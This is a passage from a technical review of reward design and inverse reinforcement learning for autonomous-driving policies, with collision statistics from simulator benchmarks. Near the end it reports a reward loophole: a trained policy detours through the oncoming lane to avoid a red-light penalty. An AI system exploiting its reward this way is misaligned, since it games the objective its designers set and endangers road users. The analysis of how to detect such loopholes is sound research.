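| Comfort weight 0.015 → 0 | 3.9% | 9.79 m/s | 5.12 | 0.437 m | 10.3% |
| Alignment weight 0.013 → 0.00025 | 4.0% | 8.93 m/s | 0.64 | 0.417 m | 9.9% |
| Centring weight 0.02 → 0 | 3.9% | 8.96 m/s | 0.59 | 0.468 m | 10.6% |
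| TTC threshold 3 s → 0 | 4.8% | 9.69 m/s | 0.23 | 0.421 m | 9.7% |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the inputs give largely independent control over the different aspects of driving. This holds well for speed and fairly well for comfort, but the test is too small to tell whether it holds for collisions. Chance alone could explain both the rise in collisions from 3.7 to 4.9 per cent and the effect of removing the TTC penalty, which has a 95 per cent interval of −0.7 to 2.9 points. The other four changes altered the outcome by a net one to three scenes out of 1,000.

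Speed and lane position can be estimated much more precisely than collision rates, because every step of a drive contributes a measurement, whereas a whole drive gives only one yes-or-no result for collisions. Distelzweig and colleagues don't report how much the distance from the centre line varies between scenes. But the car probably did drift outwards a little, because chance could explain the 4.7-centimetre increase only if the standard deviation of that distance were above half a metre, which is more than the average distance itself.

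Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, found clear effects of this sort with only 20 drives per setting. Their policy for CARLA has adjustable weights for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. Raising the speed weight from its lowest to its highest setting increased mean speed, and doing the same with the comfort weight reduced jerk (both p < 0.001). Part of each effect may come from removing the other three weights, because the weights must add up to one. The policy completed only 57 per cent of its routes on average, so a network can follow its style weights without driving well. They did not test the effect of changing the collision penalty, which they kept in a fixed part of the reward so that the car would try to avoid crashes whatever style its passenger chose.

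*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) included safety, time and energy among its adjustable objectives. In simulated motorway driving, the trade-offs between them persisted as traffic density changed.

### When a weight has nothing to change

The car's alignment stayed the same when the alignment weight fell by a factor of 52. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that the other reward terms already keep the car parallel to the lane. The small size of the alignment bonus supports this explanation. At the normal setting, a car that stays perfectly aligned for a nine-second drive earns about 0.0003 points for alignment, compared with 1 point for arriving. A car that stays 0.42 metres from the centre line for that long loses about 0.08 points, more than 250 times the alignment bonus.

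The alignment term has a larger effect on a car that drives against the lane direction, which loses about 0.07 points per second at 9 m/s. But the scenes come from recorded human drives, and the goal is where the human driver went, so the car rarely needs to turn around.

Gigaflow's policy sometimes did have such a reason, and there the alignment weight mattered. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew 200 random sets of weights, had the network drive scenes from nuPlan with each set, and grouped the resulting trajectories by similarity. They then looked for the input with the most mutual information about the groups, meaning the one that best predicts which group a trajectory will fall into. After fixing that input, they repeated the search to find the next. The first six were:

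1. the preferred position within the lane
2. how close the car must come to its goal
3. the centring weight
4. the comfort weight
5. the alignment weight
6. the weight on moving against the lane direction

With a low alignment weight, the car would make a U-turn to reach a goal behind it. With a high centring weight, it stayed in its lane even when changing lanes would have let it make more progress.

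The collision weight isn't among the six, but it may still have an influence. The method detects large differences in the path, and braking half a second earlier hardly alters the path. Crashes were also too rare in these scenes to form much of a group. Comparing ordinary trajectories from this network would reveal more about where it tends to drive than about how strongly it avoids crashing.

Testing one weight at a time can also understate its importance if another term discourages the same behavior. When Distelzweig and colleagues lowered the collision weight, the car still lost a point for every second with a TTC below 3 seconds, which separately discouraged it from getting too close. Likewise, the full collision penalty remained when they removed the TTC term. Lowering both together might increase collisions by more than the sum of the two separate effects. The aggressive style lowers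 both, but it also changes the speed limit and several other inputs.

### A town full of different drivers

Sisask and colleagues had far more data on how collisions depend on the reward weights, because they recorded collisions during training. Their map of Tartu has 436 kilometres of lanes. Each training drive takes place in a 200-by-200-metre square with 32 vehicles, which range in size from a bicycle to a bus and are all driven by the same network. There are also up to 48 stationary vehicles near the roadside, and pedestrians cross along fixed paths. Road grip and each vehicle's response to steering and acceleration also vary, and the network doesn't observe them.

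As in Gigaflow, each vehicle draws its own weights, here between 0 and 1 for collisions and for hitting the road border. The Transformer network drove for 57 simulated years in training, and the results come from the last tenth. That is almost six years of driving, compared with two and a half hours in a test of 1,000 nine-second scenes. But a policy in training still tries random actions, so its crash rates are probably higher than they would be in use.

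**Leaving the road.** Vehicles with a low road-border weight hit the border more often, but above a weight of about 0.25 the frequency stayed the same. Sisask and colleagues suggest that, beyond very low weights, a vehicle has little to gain by hitting the border. A vehicle that hits it at 10 m/s with a weight of 0.25 loses 0.5 points, as much as it gets from two route points, or about ten seconds of driving. Few shortcuts save that much time. At weights of 0.5 and above, hitting the border also ends the drive, so the vehicle loses all its later rewards, but contacts didn't become any rarer. The remaining contacts are probably mistakes, which a higher weight doesn't prevent.

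**Hitting other vehicles.** A collision involves two vehicles, each with its own weight. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one of them had a weight below 0.1, and in 8 per cent both did. Since the weights are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, it is possible to compare these shares with how common such pairs are:

| Vehicles with a weight below 0.1 | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Relative collision rate |
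|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 51% | 1 |
| One | 18% | 41% | 3.6 |
| Both | 1% | 8% | 13 |

Each careless driver multiplies the collision rate by about 3.6, since 3.6 × 3.6 is 13. A careful vehicle surrounded by careless ones would therefore crash 3.6 times as often as it does among other careful vehicles, although its own weights are the same. It would have the same collision rate as a careless vehicle surrounded by careful ones. (These ratios may be somewhat too high. A vehicle with a collision weight below 0.5 keeps driving after a crash and can crash again, while one with a higher weight can't.)

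Sisask and colleagues explain that avoiding collisions is a joint effort, so one driver can do only so much. This matters for interpreting Gigaflow's most striking result, more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. In that test, copies of the policy drove all the cars, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had set the collision weight of all 50 cars in each world to its maximum. The figure therefore applies to traffic in which every driver is careful.

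Each vehicle also gets a random lane bias, which shifts the position with the highest centring reward by up to 0.3 metres to either side. The measured lateral offset followed the bias closely. It fell short only when the bias was near 0.3 metres to the right, probably because the road edge left too little room.

### Why collisions level off

The lane bias sets a target, and the vehicle can reach nearly any target by steering slightly to one side. A collision weight sets a price, and raising a price changes behaviour only if there is a better alternative at the new price. Suppose that a car can cross a junction in three ways, where "other reward" is everything except the collision penalty:

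| | Other reward | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Without slowing | 0.80 | 10% |
| Slowing down to look | 0.79 | 4% |
| Waiting for an empty road | 0.60 | 3.5% |

Slowing down loses 0.01 points but prevents 0.06 crashes, so it becomes the best choice once the collision weight exceeds 0.01/0.06, or 0.17. Waiting loses another 0.19 points and prevents only 0.005 more crashes, so it becomes the best choice only once the weight exceeds 38. Any weight between 0.17 and 38 therefore produces the same behaviour and the same 4 per cent crash rate. On a graph of progress against collisions, slowing down is a sharp corner of the Pareto frontier. Where the frontier curves gently, as it may in dense traffic with many possible gaps, the crash rate would fall more steadily as the weight rises.

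This may be why a tenfold cut in the collision weight made so little difference in BehaviorBench. At 10 m/s, the cut lowered the total penalty only from 4 points to 1.3, because the part that depends on speed didn't change. A crash therefore still took away more points than the car earns by arriving, and it also stopped the car from arriving. In Tartu, a vehicle with a collision weight below 0.1 loses less than 0.2 points for a crash at that speed, which is less than it earns from one route point. It can also keep driving after the crash.

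Aggressive cars in BehaviorBench are therefore much more careful about crashes than the careless drivers in Tartu. Even with its collision weight at zero, a BehaviorBench car would lose a full point for a crash at 10 m/s, because part of the penalty depends on speed. To find where collisions begin to rise, Distelzweig and colleagues would have to reduce that part too, and test several values close to zero.

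## Can the learned trade-off be worked out from the driving alone?

Researchers who vary a reward weight know its value, but an analyst who tests a finished policy may have only the driving and has to infer the reward from it. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain a policy or recordings of its drives. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this problem inherently ill-posed, because several reward functions can have the same best policy.

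An analyst can often find a range for how heavily a policy weighs crashes against time. Even that range depends on assuming that the policy is skilled and that its training traffic had realistic risks.

### From lane use and collisions to weights

Abbeel and Ng simulated a car on a three-lane motorway in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). The car drove at a fixed 25 m/s, faster than all the other cars, and could steer into any lane or onto the verge on either side. One of the researchers drove it for two minutes in each of five styles. Abbeel and Ng described every moment with 15 features, which recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. A distance of zero meant a collision.

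If the reward is a weighted sum of such features, the expected return is

J = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + w₁₅μ₁₅

where each w is a weight and each μ is the discounted total of one feature over an average drive. Two policies with the same totals therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights are. The algorithm uses this to copy a driver:

1. Start with any policy.
2. Find the weights under which the human's driving beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
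3. Train a new policy on those weights and add it to the list.
4. Repeat until no weights give the human more than a small advantage.

| Demonstrated style | Time in collision, human | Time in collision, learned policy | Inferred collision weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hits as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, but leaves the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
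| Right verge, but returns to the road to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignores all other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The last two drivers spent the same share of time in collision, but one aimed at other cars while the other just stayed in its lane. The algorithm could distinguish them because its data also included lane use, and it gave the driver that aimed at other cars a collision weight 11 times as large as the other's.

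The learned policies copied the styles well, but the weights are less reliable. Abbeel and Ng warn that their algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the true reward. For the first driver, whose highest priority was to avoid collisions, a tenth of a second in contact loses 0.077 points. The same time in the right lane instead of the middle one gains 0.024. By these weights, a third of a second in the preferred lane makes up for a tenth of a second in collision. (The comparison leaves out the weights on distance, which the published table omits.)

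Human drivers are also inconsistent. Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assumed only that better trajectories are more likely:

P(τ) = exp(G(τ)) / (sum of exp(G) over all possible trajectories)

A trajectory is 2.7 times as likely as one whose return G is one point lower. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's average features match those in the recordings. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that the method correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes in data held back for testing.

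Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to drive a real car on the Las Vegas Strip. They trained their planner on 556 hours of human driving. It generates 50 to 150 trajectories, a hand-written safety filter removes those that could lead to a collision, and a learned network scores the rest. In simulation, removing TTC from the network's inputs raised the collision measure from 0.001 to 0.055 and the tailgating measure from 0.015 to 0.070.

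TTC was clearly important to the scores, but the scores are weak evidence of how much crash risk the human drivers would accept to save time. The filter rejects the most dangerous options before the network scores them. The researchers also left out recordings with lane changes, which removed most of the overtaking.

### What an overtaking decision reveals

Suppose a policy can overtake a slow lorry or stay behind it. Let V be the value of the time saved and p the probability of a crash. Let C be the full loss from a crash compared with a successful pass, including any points the car would have earned afterwards. Overtaking then has a higher expected return than waiting if

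V > pC

In tests, the policy overtakes when the crash risk is 1 per cent and refuses when it is 3 per cent. The value of the time saved, V, is therefore between 0.01 and 0.03 times the collision penalty, C, which makes the penalty between 33 and 100 times V. If overtaking saves 8 seconds and every second is worth the same, a crash counts as much as a delay of 4 to 13 minutes. Another test at 2 per cent would narrow the range to 33–50 if the policy overtakes, or 50–100 if it refuses.

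The analyst first has to measure the crash risk by making the car overtake many times in a simulator, even when the policy would have chosen not to. Estimating a risk of 1 per cent to within a fifth of its value takes about 9,600 forced attempts.

The larger difficulty is that the policy learned from the risks in its training traffic, which may differ from those in the test. Suppose oncoming cars braked to make room during training, so the same manoeuvres led to a crash only a fifth as often. The policy's choices in the test would then reflect only a fifth of the actual risk. The manoeuvres it made in the test would have carried a 0.2 per cent crash risk in training, and those it declined a 0.6 per cent risk, so the true ratio would be between 167 and 500.

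The policy appears five times as tolerant of crashes as its reward made it. Raising the collision penalty would address the wrong problem. If the developer retrained the policy with the same reward among realistic drivers, it would not attempt any pass with a crash risk above a threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent.

Economists who infer preferences from choices often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust describe as a strong assumption. They also describe the opposite calculation, in which researchers assumed that professional tennis players wanted only to win the game and worked out what the players believed about their serves. A developer who knows the reward can do the same with a driving policy. If C is 300 times V and the policy overtakes at a true risk of 1 per cent, it is acting as if the risk were below 0.33 per cent.

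Asking people which drive they prefer doesn't avoid the problem. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes pairs of drives along the same route. In one drive the car stays behind a slow vehicle, and in the other it legally overtakes. A person may prefer the drive that stays behind because they care little about the time saved, or because they don't trust the car to get back into its lane.

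The risk also depends on how the other driver responds. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) included that response when fitting weights to recordings from German motorways. In its model, one driver cuts into a small gap or stays in lane, while the driver behind the gap yields or keeps going. The best versions predicted more than 75 per cent of outcomes correctly, but at most 51 per cent of the cut-ins they predicted took place, and they detected at most 49 per cent of the real ones. In an earlier model with weights set in advance, only 4.4 per cent of predicted cut-ins took place. The fitted weights are still weak evidence of why drivers make these risky manoeuvres, because the model missed more than half of them.

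Other factors the analyst leaves out can also distort the weights. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns that a learned reward can absorb the effects of beliefs and constraints missing from the model. If a car keeps long gaps because its brakes are weak, an analyst who doesn't know about the brakes will infer a high collision penalty.

### Why many rewards fit the same driving

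Even with accurate risk estimates and a perfectly skilled policy, the analyst can't work out the exact reward from the driving. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the driving, so the analyst can recover at most the ratios between them. The policy's choices may only narrow those ratios to a range, as in the overtaking example. That range can be very wide if the policy had few options, since a weight can then change a lot without affecting the driving.

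Maximum-entropy methods seem to avoid this by producing a single value. Suppose the policy overtakes in 73 per cent of attempts when the risk is 1 per cent and in 27 per cent when it is 3 per cent. With two options, the formula becomes

P(overtake) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V − pC)))

which gives V − 0.01C = 1 and V − 0.03C = −1. The solution is V = 2 and C = 100, a ratio of exactly 50. If the policy were more consistent and overtook in 88 and 12 per cent of attempts, both values would double and the ratio would stay the same. The overall size of the weights therefore measures consistency. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) makes the same point about weights it fits to people driving small vehicles.

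The single value depends on assuming that choices become more random as the options get closer in return. A trained network's randomness may have other sources, such as a bonus for exploration during training. And if the recorded drivers never choose a trajectory with a crash, a larger collision weight always fits the data at least as well as a smaller one, so something else has to stop the weight from growing. The fitting formula in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation* includes a small penalty on large weights. With such a formula, a collision weight fitted to crash-free driving would partly reflect this penalty.

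A less obvious ambiguity comes from shaping, which means adding rewards that guide the car during the drive. Some shaping terms change the best policy and others don't. The harmless kind gives every situation s a value Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(next situation) − Φ(present situation)

to the reward at each step. Suppose that a route is 100 metres long, arriving earns 1 point and crashing loses 4. Let the potential rise by 0.01 per metre and return to zero when the drive ends. Without discounting, the rewards are:

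| | Original reward | With shaping | Return under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 1 on arrival | 1 on the way, 0 on arrival | 1 |
| Crashes after 50 m | −4 at the crash | 0.5 on the way, −4.5 at the crash | −4 |
| Crashes after 90 m | −4 at the crash | 0.9 on the way, −4.9 at the crash | −4 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One reward function pays only for arriving, and the other pays only for progress and has a higher collision penalty. Every drive has the same return under both, so no recording could show which of them trained the policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that this ambiguity remains however much data the analyst has. (The progress points in most of the older driving rewards are not of this harmless kind, because a crashed car keeps them.)

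The ambiguity matters in practice when the traffic changes. Suppose V is 1, C is 50 and the crash risk is 1 per cent, so overtaking is worth 0.5 points on average. A fixed reward of 0.5 for pulling out would fit the driving perfectly. In traffic with a 3 per cent risk, overtaking is worth −0.5 points on average, but the fixed reward would still predict that the policy overtakes.

Rawat and Rust report a proof that observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. The proof requires behaviour that suits each environment, but a finished policy often can't detect that the traffic has changed, so it drives as before. To use the result, a developer would have to train a separate policy in each kind of traffic with the same reward, which an outside analyst can't do.

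### Preference or lack of skill?

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the driver is at least roughly maximising some reward. So if a policy crashes because it is unskilled, the algorithm may infer a low collision penalty from the crashes.

*A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (Xie and Liu, 2026) shows how large this error could be. Xie and Liu trained policies to cross a junction without traffic lights, using four algorithms and the same reward function for all four. The car loses 6 points for every quarter of a second it stands still. It loses at least 385 points if it comes within half a metre of another vehicle, which counts as a collision.

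For comparison, a slow but powerful optimiser searched for the best sequence of accelerations from each starting situation. It took about six minutes per situation, while the trained policies needed less than a thousandth of a second per decision. The return gap is the optimiser's average return minus the policy's.

| | Return gap | Collisions in 20,000 drives |
|---|---|---|
| RCPI | 0.55 | 1 |
| D-DDPG | 9.92 | 26 |
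| DQN | 18.40 | 79 |
| FVI | 20.98 | 20 |

The DQN policies crashed 79 times as often as the RCPI policies, although their reward functions were identical. Someone with only the trajectories might wrongly conclude that DQN's reward had a much lower collision penalty. The optimiser never crashed and had a higher average return than any of the four algorithms, so DQN's collisions look like failures of learning rather than risks that the reward made worthwhile.

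Xie and Liu attribute RCPI's advantage to how it evaluates actions. In training, it simulates each possible action to the end of the drive and adds up the actual rewards. The other three rely partly on a network's estimate of what will happen later, and errors in those estimates can build up.

A large return gap doesn't always mean many crashes. FVI has the largest gap but fewer collisions than DQN or D-DDPG. Xie and Liu explain that collisions are too rare to affect the average return much. An analyst who wants to understand a particular crash should therefore compare the policy with the optimiser from the moments just before it.

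The optimiser must also work with the same information as the policy. In this experiment the other cars kept a constant speed, so the optimiser could calculate exactly where they would be. On a real road, an optimiser given the other cars' future positions would never need to take a risk, and even a sensible risk by the policy would look like a mistake in comparison. The optimiser's result is also not always the best possible. On the easiest layout, RCPI scored 0.15 points higher, so a small gap between the policy and the optimiser shows only that the optimiser found little to improve.

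All of this requires the reward function. An analyst who has it can work out how an ideal policy would weigh crashes against time, and needs the driving only to find out how closely the trained policy matches that trade-off. The gap could also be calculated under an inferred reward, but that reward may already treat the policy's mistakes as preferences.

### Changing one gap or one delay

An analyst who doesn't have the reward function can learn more from controlled tests than from ordinary driving. For the stopped van, the analyst could place the oncoming car 40 metres away, then 50, then 60, and so on, with everything else unchanged. A policy that weighs risk against time should wait at short distances and pull out beyond some distance. If it pulls out at 60 metres, waits at 70 and pulls out again at 80, no single trade-off explains its choices unless the risk also rises and falls over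 those distances. If the risk doesn't change that way, lack of skill is the more likely explanation.

The other useful test is to vary the delay. The analyst keeps the first gap the same but lengthens the line of oncoming cars behind it, so waiting takes longer. If the policy is trading risk for time, it should accept more risk when the delay is longer. A policy that requires the same gap however long the delay may have learned a fixed habit.

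Varying the delay can also separate rewards that agree in a single scene. In the earlier example of the van, Cornelisse and colleagues' discounted reward made it worth pulling out at any crash risk below about 23 per cent when waiting took 8 seconds longer. An undiscounted reward with the same +1 and −1, and a penalty of 0.054 points per second, has the same threshold. The two differ at other delays:

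| Extra delay from waiting | Highest acceptable crash risk, discounted | Highest acceptable crash risk, time penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 8% | 6% |
| 8 s | 23% | 23% |
| 16 s | 34% | 47% |
| 30 s | 40% | 88% |

A policy with the time penalty would accept a certain crash rather than wait more than 34 seconds, while a policy with discounting would never accept a crash risk above 43 per cent, however long the wait. An analyst who tested only the 8-second delay could not tell which policy they had.

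But the policy has to be able to observe the delay. The Tartu policy receives information only about objects within 100 metres. If the oncoming cars drive at 10 m/s, the policy can observe at most 10 seconds of traffic, so lines of cars that take 16 and 30 seconds to pass would look the same.

How far ahead a driver plans has a similar effect to discounting. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, point out that different combinations of reward and planning can produce the same behaviour. They studied 47 people who overtook cars in a driving game. A standard method, which assumes that people plan without a time limit, predicted 62.9 per cent of their actions in new drives. Kim and colleagues' method, which assumes that people plan 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead depending on the situation, predicted 71.8 per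 cent. The rewards inferred by the two methods were consistent with each other, so much of the improvement probably came from the better model of planning.

Controlled tests can also show whether a policy uses a piece of information at all. Sisask and colleagues created 63 scenes in which a vehicle on a main road and another on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. The side road had a stop line, so the vehicle on it should have given way, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the scenes. There were no collisions. When they hid the stop lines from the network, the order in which the vehicles went changed in only one scene. Without this second test, an analyst might have concluded that the policy detected the lines but disregarded them.

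They also tested the policy in 64 scenes with a pedestrian at a crossing. The car stopped in 39 per cent of scenes when the pedestrian was waiting at the roadside, but in only 14 per cent when the pedestrian was already walking across. In another 71 per cent of the scenes with a walking pedestrian, the car let the pedestrian go first and passed behind them, and in the remaining 15 per cent it drove across in front of them. Counting only stops would therefore have made the policy look more dangerous around walking pedestrians than it was.

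### Does the reward pay for the odd behaviour?

A policy may also do something dangerous because the reward has a loophole, a way to earn a high return that the designer didn't intend. To test for this, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the trajectory as little as possible to remove the behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

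Loopholes in a reward function can be subtle. Knox and colleagues mention a racing policy that didn't take the fastest line round the track because it was rewarded for staying in the middle.

More dangerously, the Tartu policy detours through the oncoming lane and so avoids the penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light.

Here is the test with every weight at its maximum. Each second of waiting puts the car about 0.05 points behind on route points. The heading term deducts up to 0.25 points per second for facing against the lane. Suppose that the light stays red for 8 seconds and that the detour takes one second:

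| | Red-light penalty | Wrong-way penalty | Lost progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes round the line | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Waits for green | 0 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Drives over the line | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Going round the line scores highest here, so this is a loophole, but it doesn't score highest at every light. If the detour took two seconds, the car would lose 0.5 points and waiting would be better. The risk of a head-on collision hardly changes the result. At 10 m/s the collision penalty is 2 points, so a 1 per cent risk subtracts 0.02 points, plus a small amount for the progress a crash would prevent.

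Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through a junction on a red light. If this penalty were also 1 point, going round the line would score −1.25 and waiting would be the best choice. Raising the existing penalty would not affect the detour, because the car never touches the line.

The detour accounts for only about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. The rest counted as violations under CARLA's rules but not under the training reward. None of the 110 would have led to a red-light penalty in training, so an analyst can't infer from them how strongly the policy avoids that penalty, or conclude that it learned to treat red lights as unimportant.

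A policy won't necessarily use a loophole in its reward. As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow's training handled red lights in much the same way as theirs. But on CARLA's original test routes, Gigaflow's policy ran 0.01 red lights per kilometre, while theirs ran 2.20.

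## Do the measurements hold among other drivers, including human ones?

A policy's collision rate depends on the traffic around it. Among different drivers, the same policy can crash many times as often, and the ranking of two policies can reverse. Simulators don't contain real human drivers, so researchers test policies in several kinds of simulated traffic and check how closely the results agree.

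### The same policy in different traffic

Distelzweig and colleagues ran several drivers through the same 1,000 interactive scenes with eight kinds of traffic. The table gives the share of drives with an at-fault collision for five of the eight. The reward-conditioned policy drives the cautious cars in its cautious style.

| Tested driver | Among PPO cars | Among IDM cars | Among SMART cars | Among cautious cars | Log replay |
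|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained by self-play | 0.5% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | 21.2% |
| SMART, which imitates humans | 3.5% | 14.3% | 4.3% | 35.7% | 8.7% |
| IDM | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 11.1% | 3.6% |
| PDM | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| PDM+PPO | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 11.5% |

The PPO policy caused a collision in 5 drives when copies of it drove the other cars, in 40 among IDM cars and in 212 under log replay. In 1,000 random scenes the rates were lower but rose in the same order, at 0.3, 1.4 and 9.5 per cent.

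Whether PPO or SMART looks safer also depends on the traffic. SMART crashed three and a half times as often as PPO among IDM cars, but less than half as often as PPO under log replay.

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that PPO overfits to its training partners, meaning it learned behaviour that works with copies of itself but not with other drivers. The other rows of the table suggest that this is only part of the explanation. IDM, PDM and SMART never trained with PPO cars, yet they too had their lowest collision rates among them (IDM's rate was equally low among SMART cars). PPO cars seem to be good at getting out of the way, which makes them easy for any policy to drive among. When IDM cars replaced them, PDM's collision rate doubled, SMART's quadrupled and PPO's rose eightfold, though five collisions are too few to measure that last ratio precisely.

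More surprisingly, IDM, PDM and SMART all crashed most often among the cautious drivers, who try to stay below 10 m/s, brake often and sometimes stop to let others through. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that SMART is poorly adapted to drivers who yield so much. In Tartu, by contrast, careful drivers made the traffic safer for everyone, but there one network drove all the vehicles and had been trained with the whole range of drivers.

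### What log replay gets wrong

Suppose a recorded driver crossed a junction, and a driver on the side road waited for them to pass before pulling out. If the tested car reaches the junction two seconds later than the recorded driver did, the replayed car on the side road still pulls out into its path, although a real driver would have kept waiting. If the front of the tested car hits the replayed car, the benchmark counts the collision as the tested car's fault.

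Replay can also make a driver look too safe. The recordings contain hardly any crashes, so a car that follows the recorded path at the recorded speed will rarely crash, even if it ignores the traffic. SMART learned from Waymo recordings, which may be why it crashes less under replay than among IDM cars. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies against replayed cars. These had at-fault collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of replay drives, but in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of drives when copies of the policy drove all the cars.

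The rule-based drivers give a rough idea of how much replay inflated the figures in BehaviorBench. IDM and PDM had about twice as many at-fault collisions under replay as among IDM cars, while PPO had five times as many. PPO's rate rose from 4 to 21 per cent. Doubling would account for a rise to 8 per cent, and the other 13 points may come from its reliance on other cars to react. However, PPO also reached its goal three times as often as PDM under replay, so it probably encountered more traffic, and the published totals don't separate the two effects.

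Replay doesn't always produce a high at-fault rate. In the AETHER tests, Li and colleagues found slightly fewer at-fault collisions under replay than in reactive traffic. The effect of replay seems to depend on how far the tested car departs from what the recorded driver did.

### Why longer training didn't close the gap

Distelzweig and colleagues saved their self-play policy at intervals during 100 billion steps of training and tested each version. Its at-fault rate among IDM cars stayed about ten times its rate among copies of itself, with no steady improvement. The gap was even larger for a second policy, trained with a more detailed reward that covered comfort and lane-keeping.

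Self-play improves a policy only at driving among the partners it trains with. Once copies of the policy rarely collide with each other, it has few crashes left to learn from.

More training may help a policy whose partners vary. Wei and colleagues gave their reward-conditioned policy another billion steps of ordinary self-play. Its at-fault rate, averaged over all eight kinds of traffic, fell from 3.75 to 2.17 per cent. Its benchmark score barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.7, because most of its failures had been timeouts, and it now completed only 5 per cent of those drives. The score rose by two points among IDM cars and fell by two under log replay.

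### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tried to make self-play policies fit in with human drivers by adding a small amount of human driving data to the training. They call the method spiced self-play.

They first took 200 nine-second recordings of Waymo cars driven by expert humans, 30 minutes in total. For every tenth of a second, they worked out which simulator action would have produced the recorded movement. They then trained a network, called the anchor, to predict that action from what the car could observe. The anchor drives badly by itself. Among replayed cars, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 per cent of drives.

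Next, they froze the anchor and trained a new policy from scratch, with the same simple reward as their plain self-play policies. The training objective now included a penalty for departing from the anchor:

penalty = λ × average of [ Σ τ(a) log(τ(a)/π(a)) ]

τ(a) is the probability that the anchor gives to action a, π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to it, and λ is 0.075. The sum over all actions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two networks agree and large when the policy gives almost no probability to an action that a human would probably take. The average is over the situations that the policy reaches in training.

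Suppose the anchor waits at the stopped van 80 per cent of the time and pulls out the other 20 per cent. A policy that waits 70 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.03, while one that waits only 10 per cent of the time has a divergence of 1.36. The penalty is the same whether or not pulling out leads to a crash.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies among copies of themselves, under log replay and among IDM cars. These are the results under replay and among copies, in 10,000 scenes that the policies hadn't trained on:

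| | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 30 hours | SMART, 52 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay: at-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Replay: all collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| Replay: left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Replay: route progress | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 88.5% |
| Copies: all collisions | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 6.1% |

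Training with thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and the cars got just as far. More data made little further difference. SMART learned from about 2,500 times as much human driving but had more than twice as many at-fault collisions.

The improvement is smaller when all collisions and road departures are counted. With 30 minutes of human data, collisions that the benchmark excused rose from 0.6 to 1.3 per cent of drives, and cars left the road more than twice as often. The total collision and road-departure rates add up to 3.3 per cent without human data, 3.4 per cent with 30 minutes of it and 2.8 per cent with three hours.

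Some of these extra failures may be artefacts of the test. A replayed car is more likely to run into the back of a car that drives at a human pace than one that drives faster. When Cornelisse and colleagues converted the human recordings into simulator actions and played them back, 1.2 per cent of the drives also counted as leaving the road, so the spiced policies may be following human paths that touch the edge of the road on the map.

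The table covers the best policy for each amount of human data, so it doesn't show how much the benefit varies between training runs. The number of road scenes used in training also had a large effect. Without any human data, increasing it from 100 to 10,000 cut the at-fault collision rate under replay from 29.9 to 4.1 per cent in the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths. Adding 30 minutes of human driving then reduced the rate to 2.4 per cent.

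The remaining crashes were also milder. Cornelisse and colleagues calculated Delta-V for at-fault collisions. It exceeded 15 mph, above which serious injury becomes much more likely, in 23.3 per cent of the plain policy's crashes and 2.0 per cent of the spiced policy's. The policies had 213 and 62 at-fault collisions respectively, but no whole number of crashes out of those totals gives these percentages. They would fit 20 crashes out of 86 and one out of 51, so the severity figures may cover only some of the collisions. Even so, a fall from about 20 severe crashes to one is unlikely to be chance.

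### Is the spiced policy more cautious?

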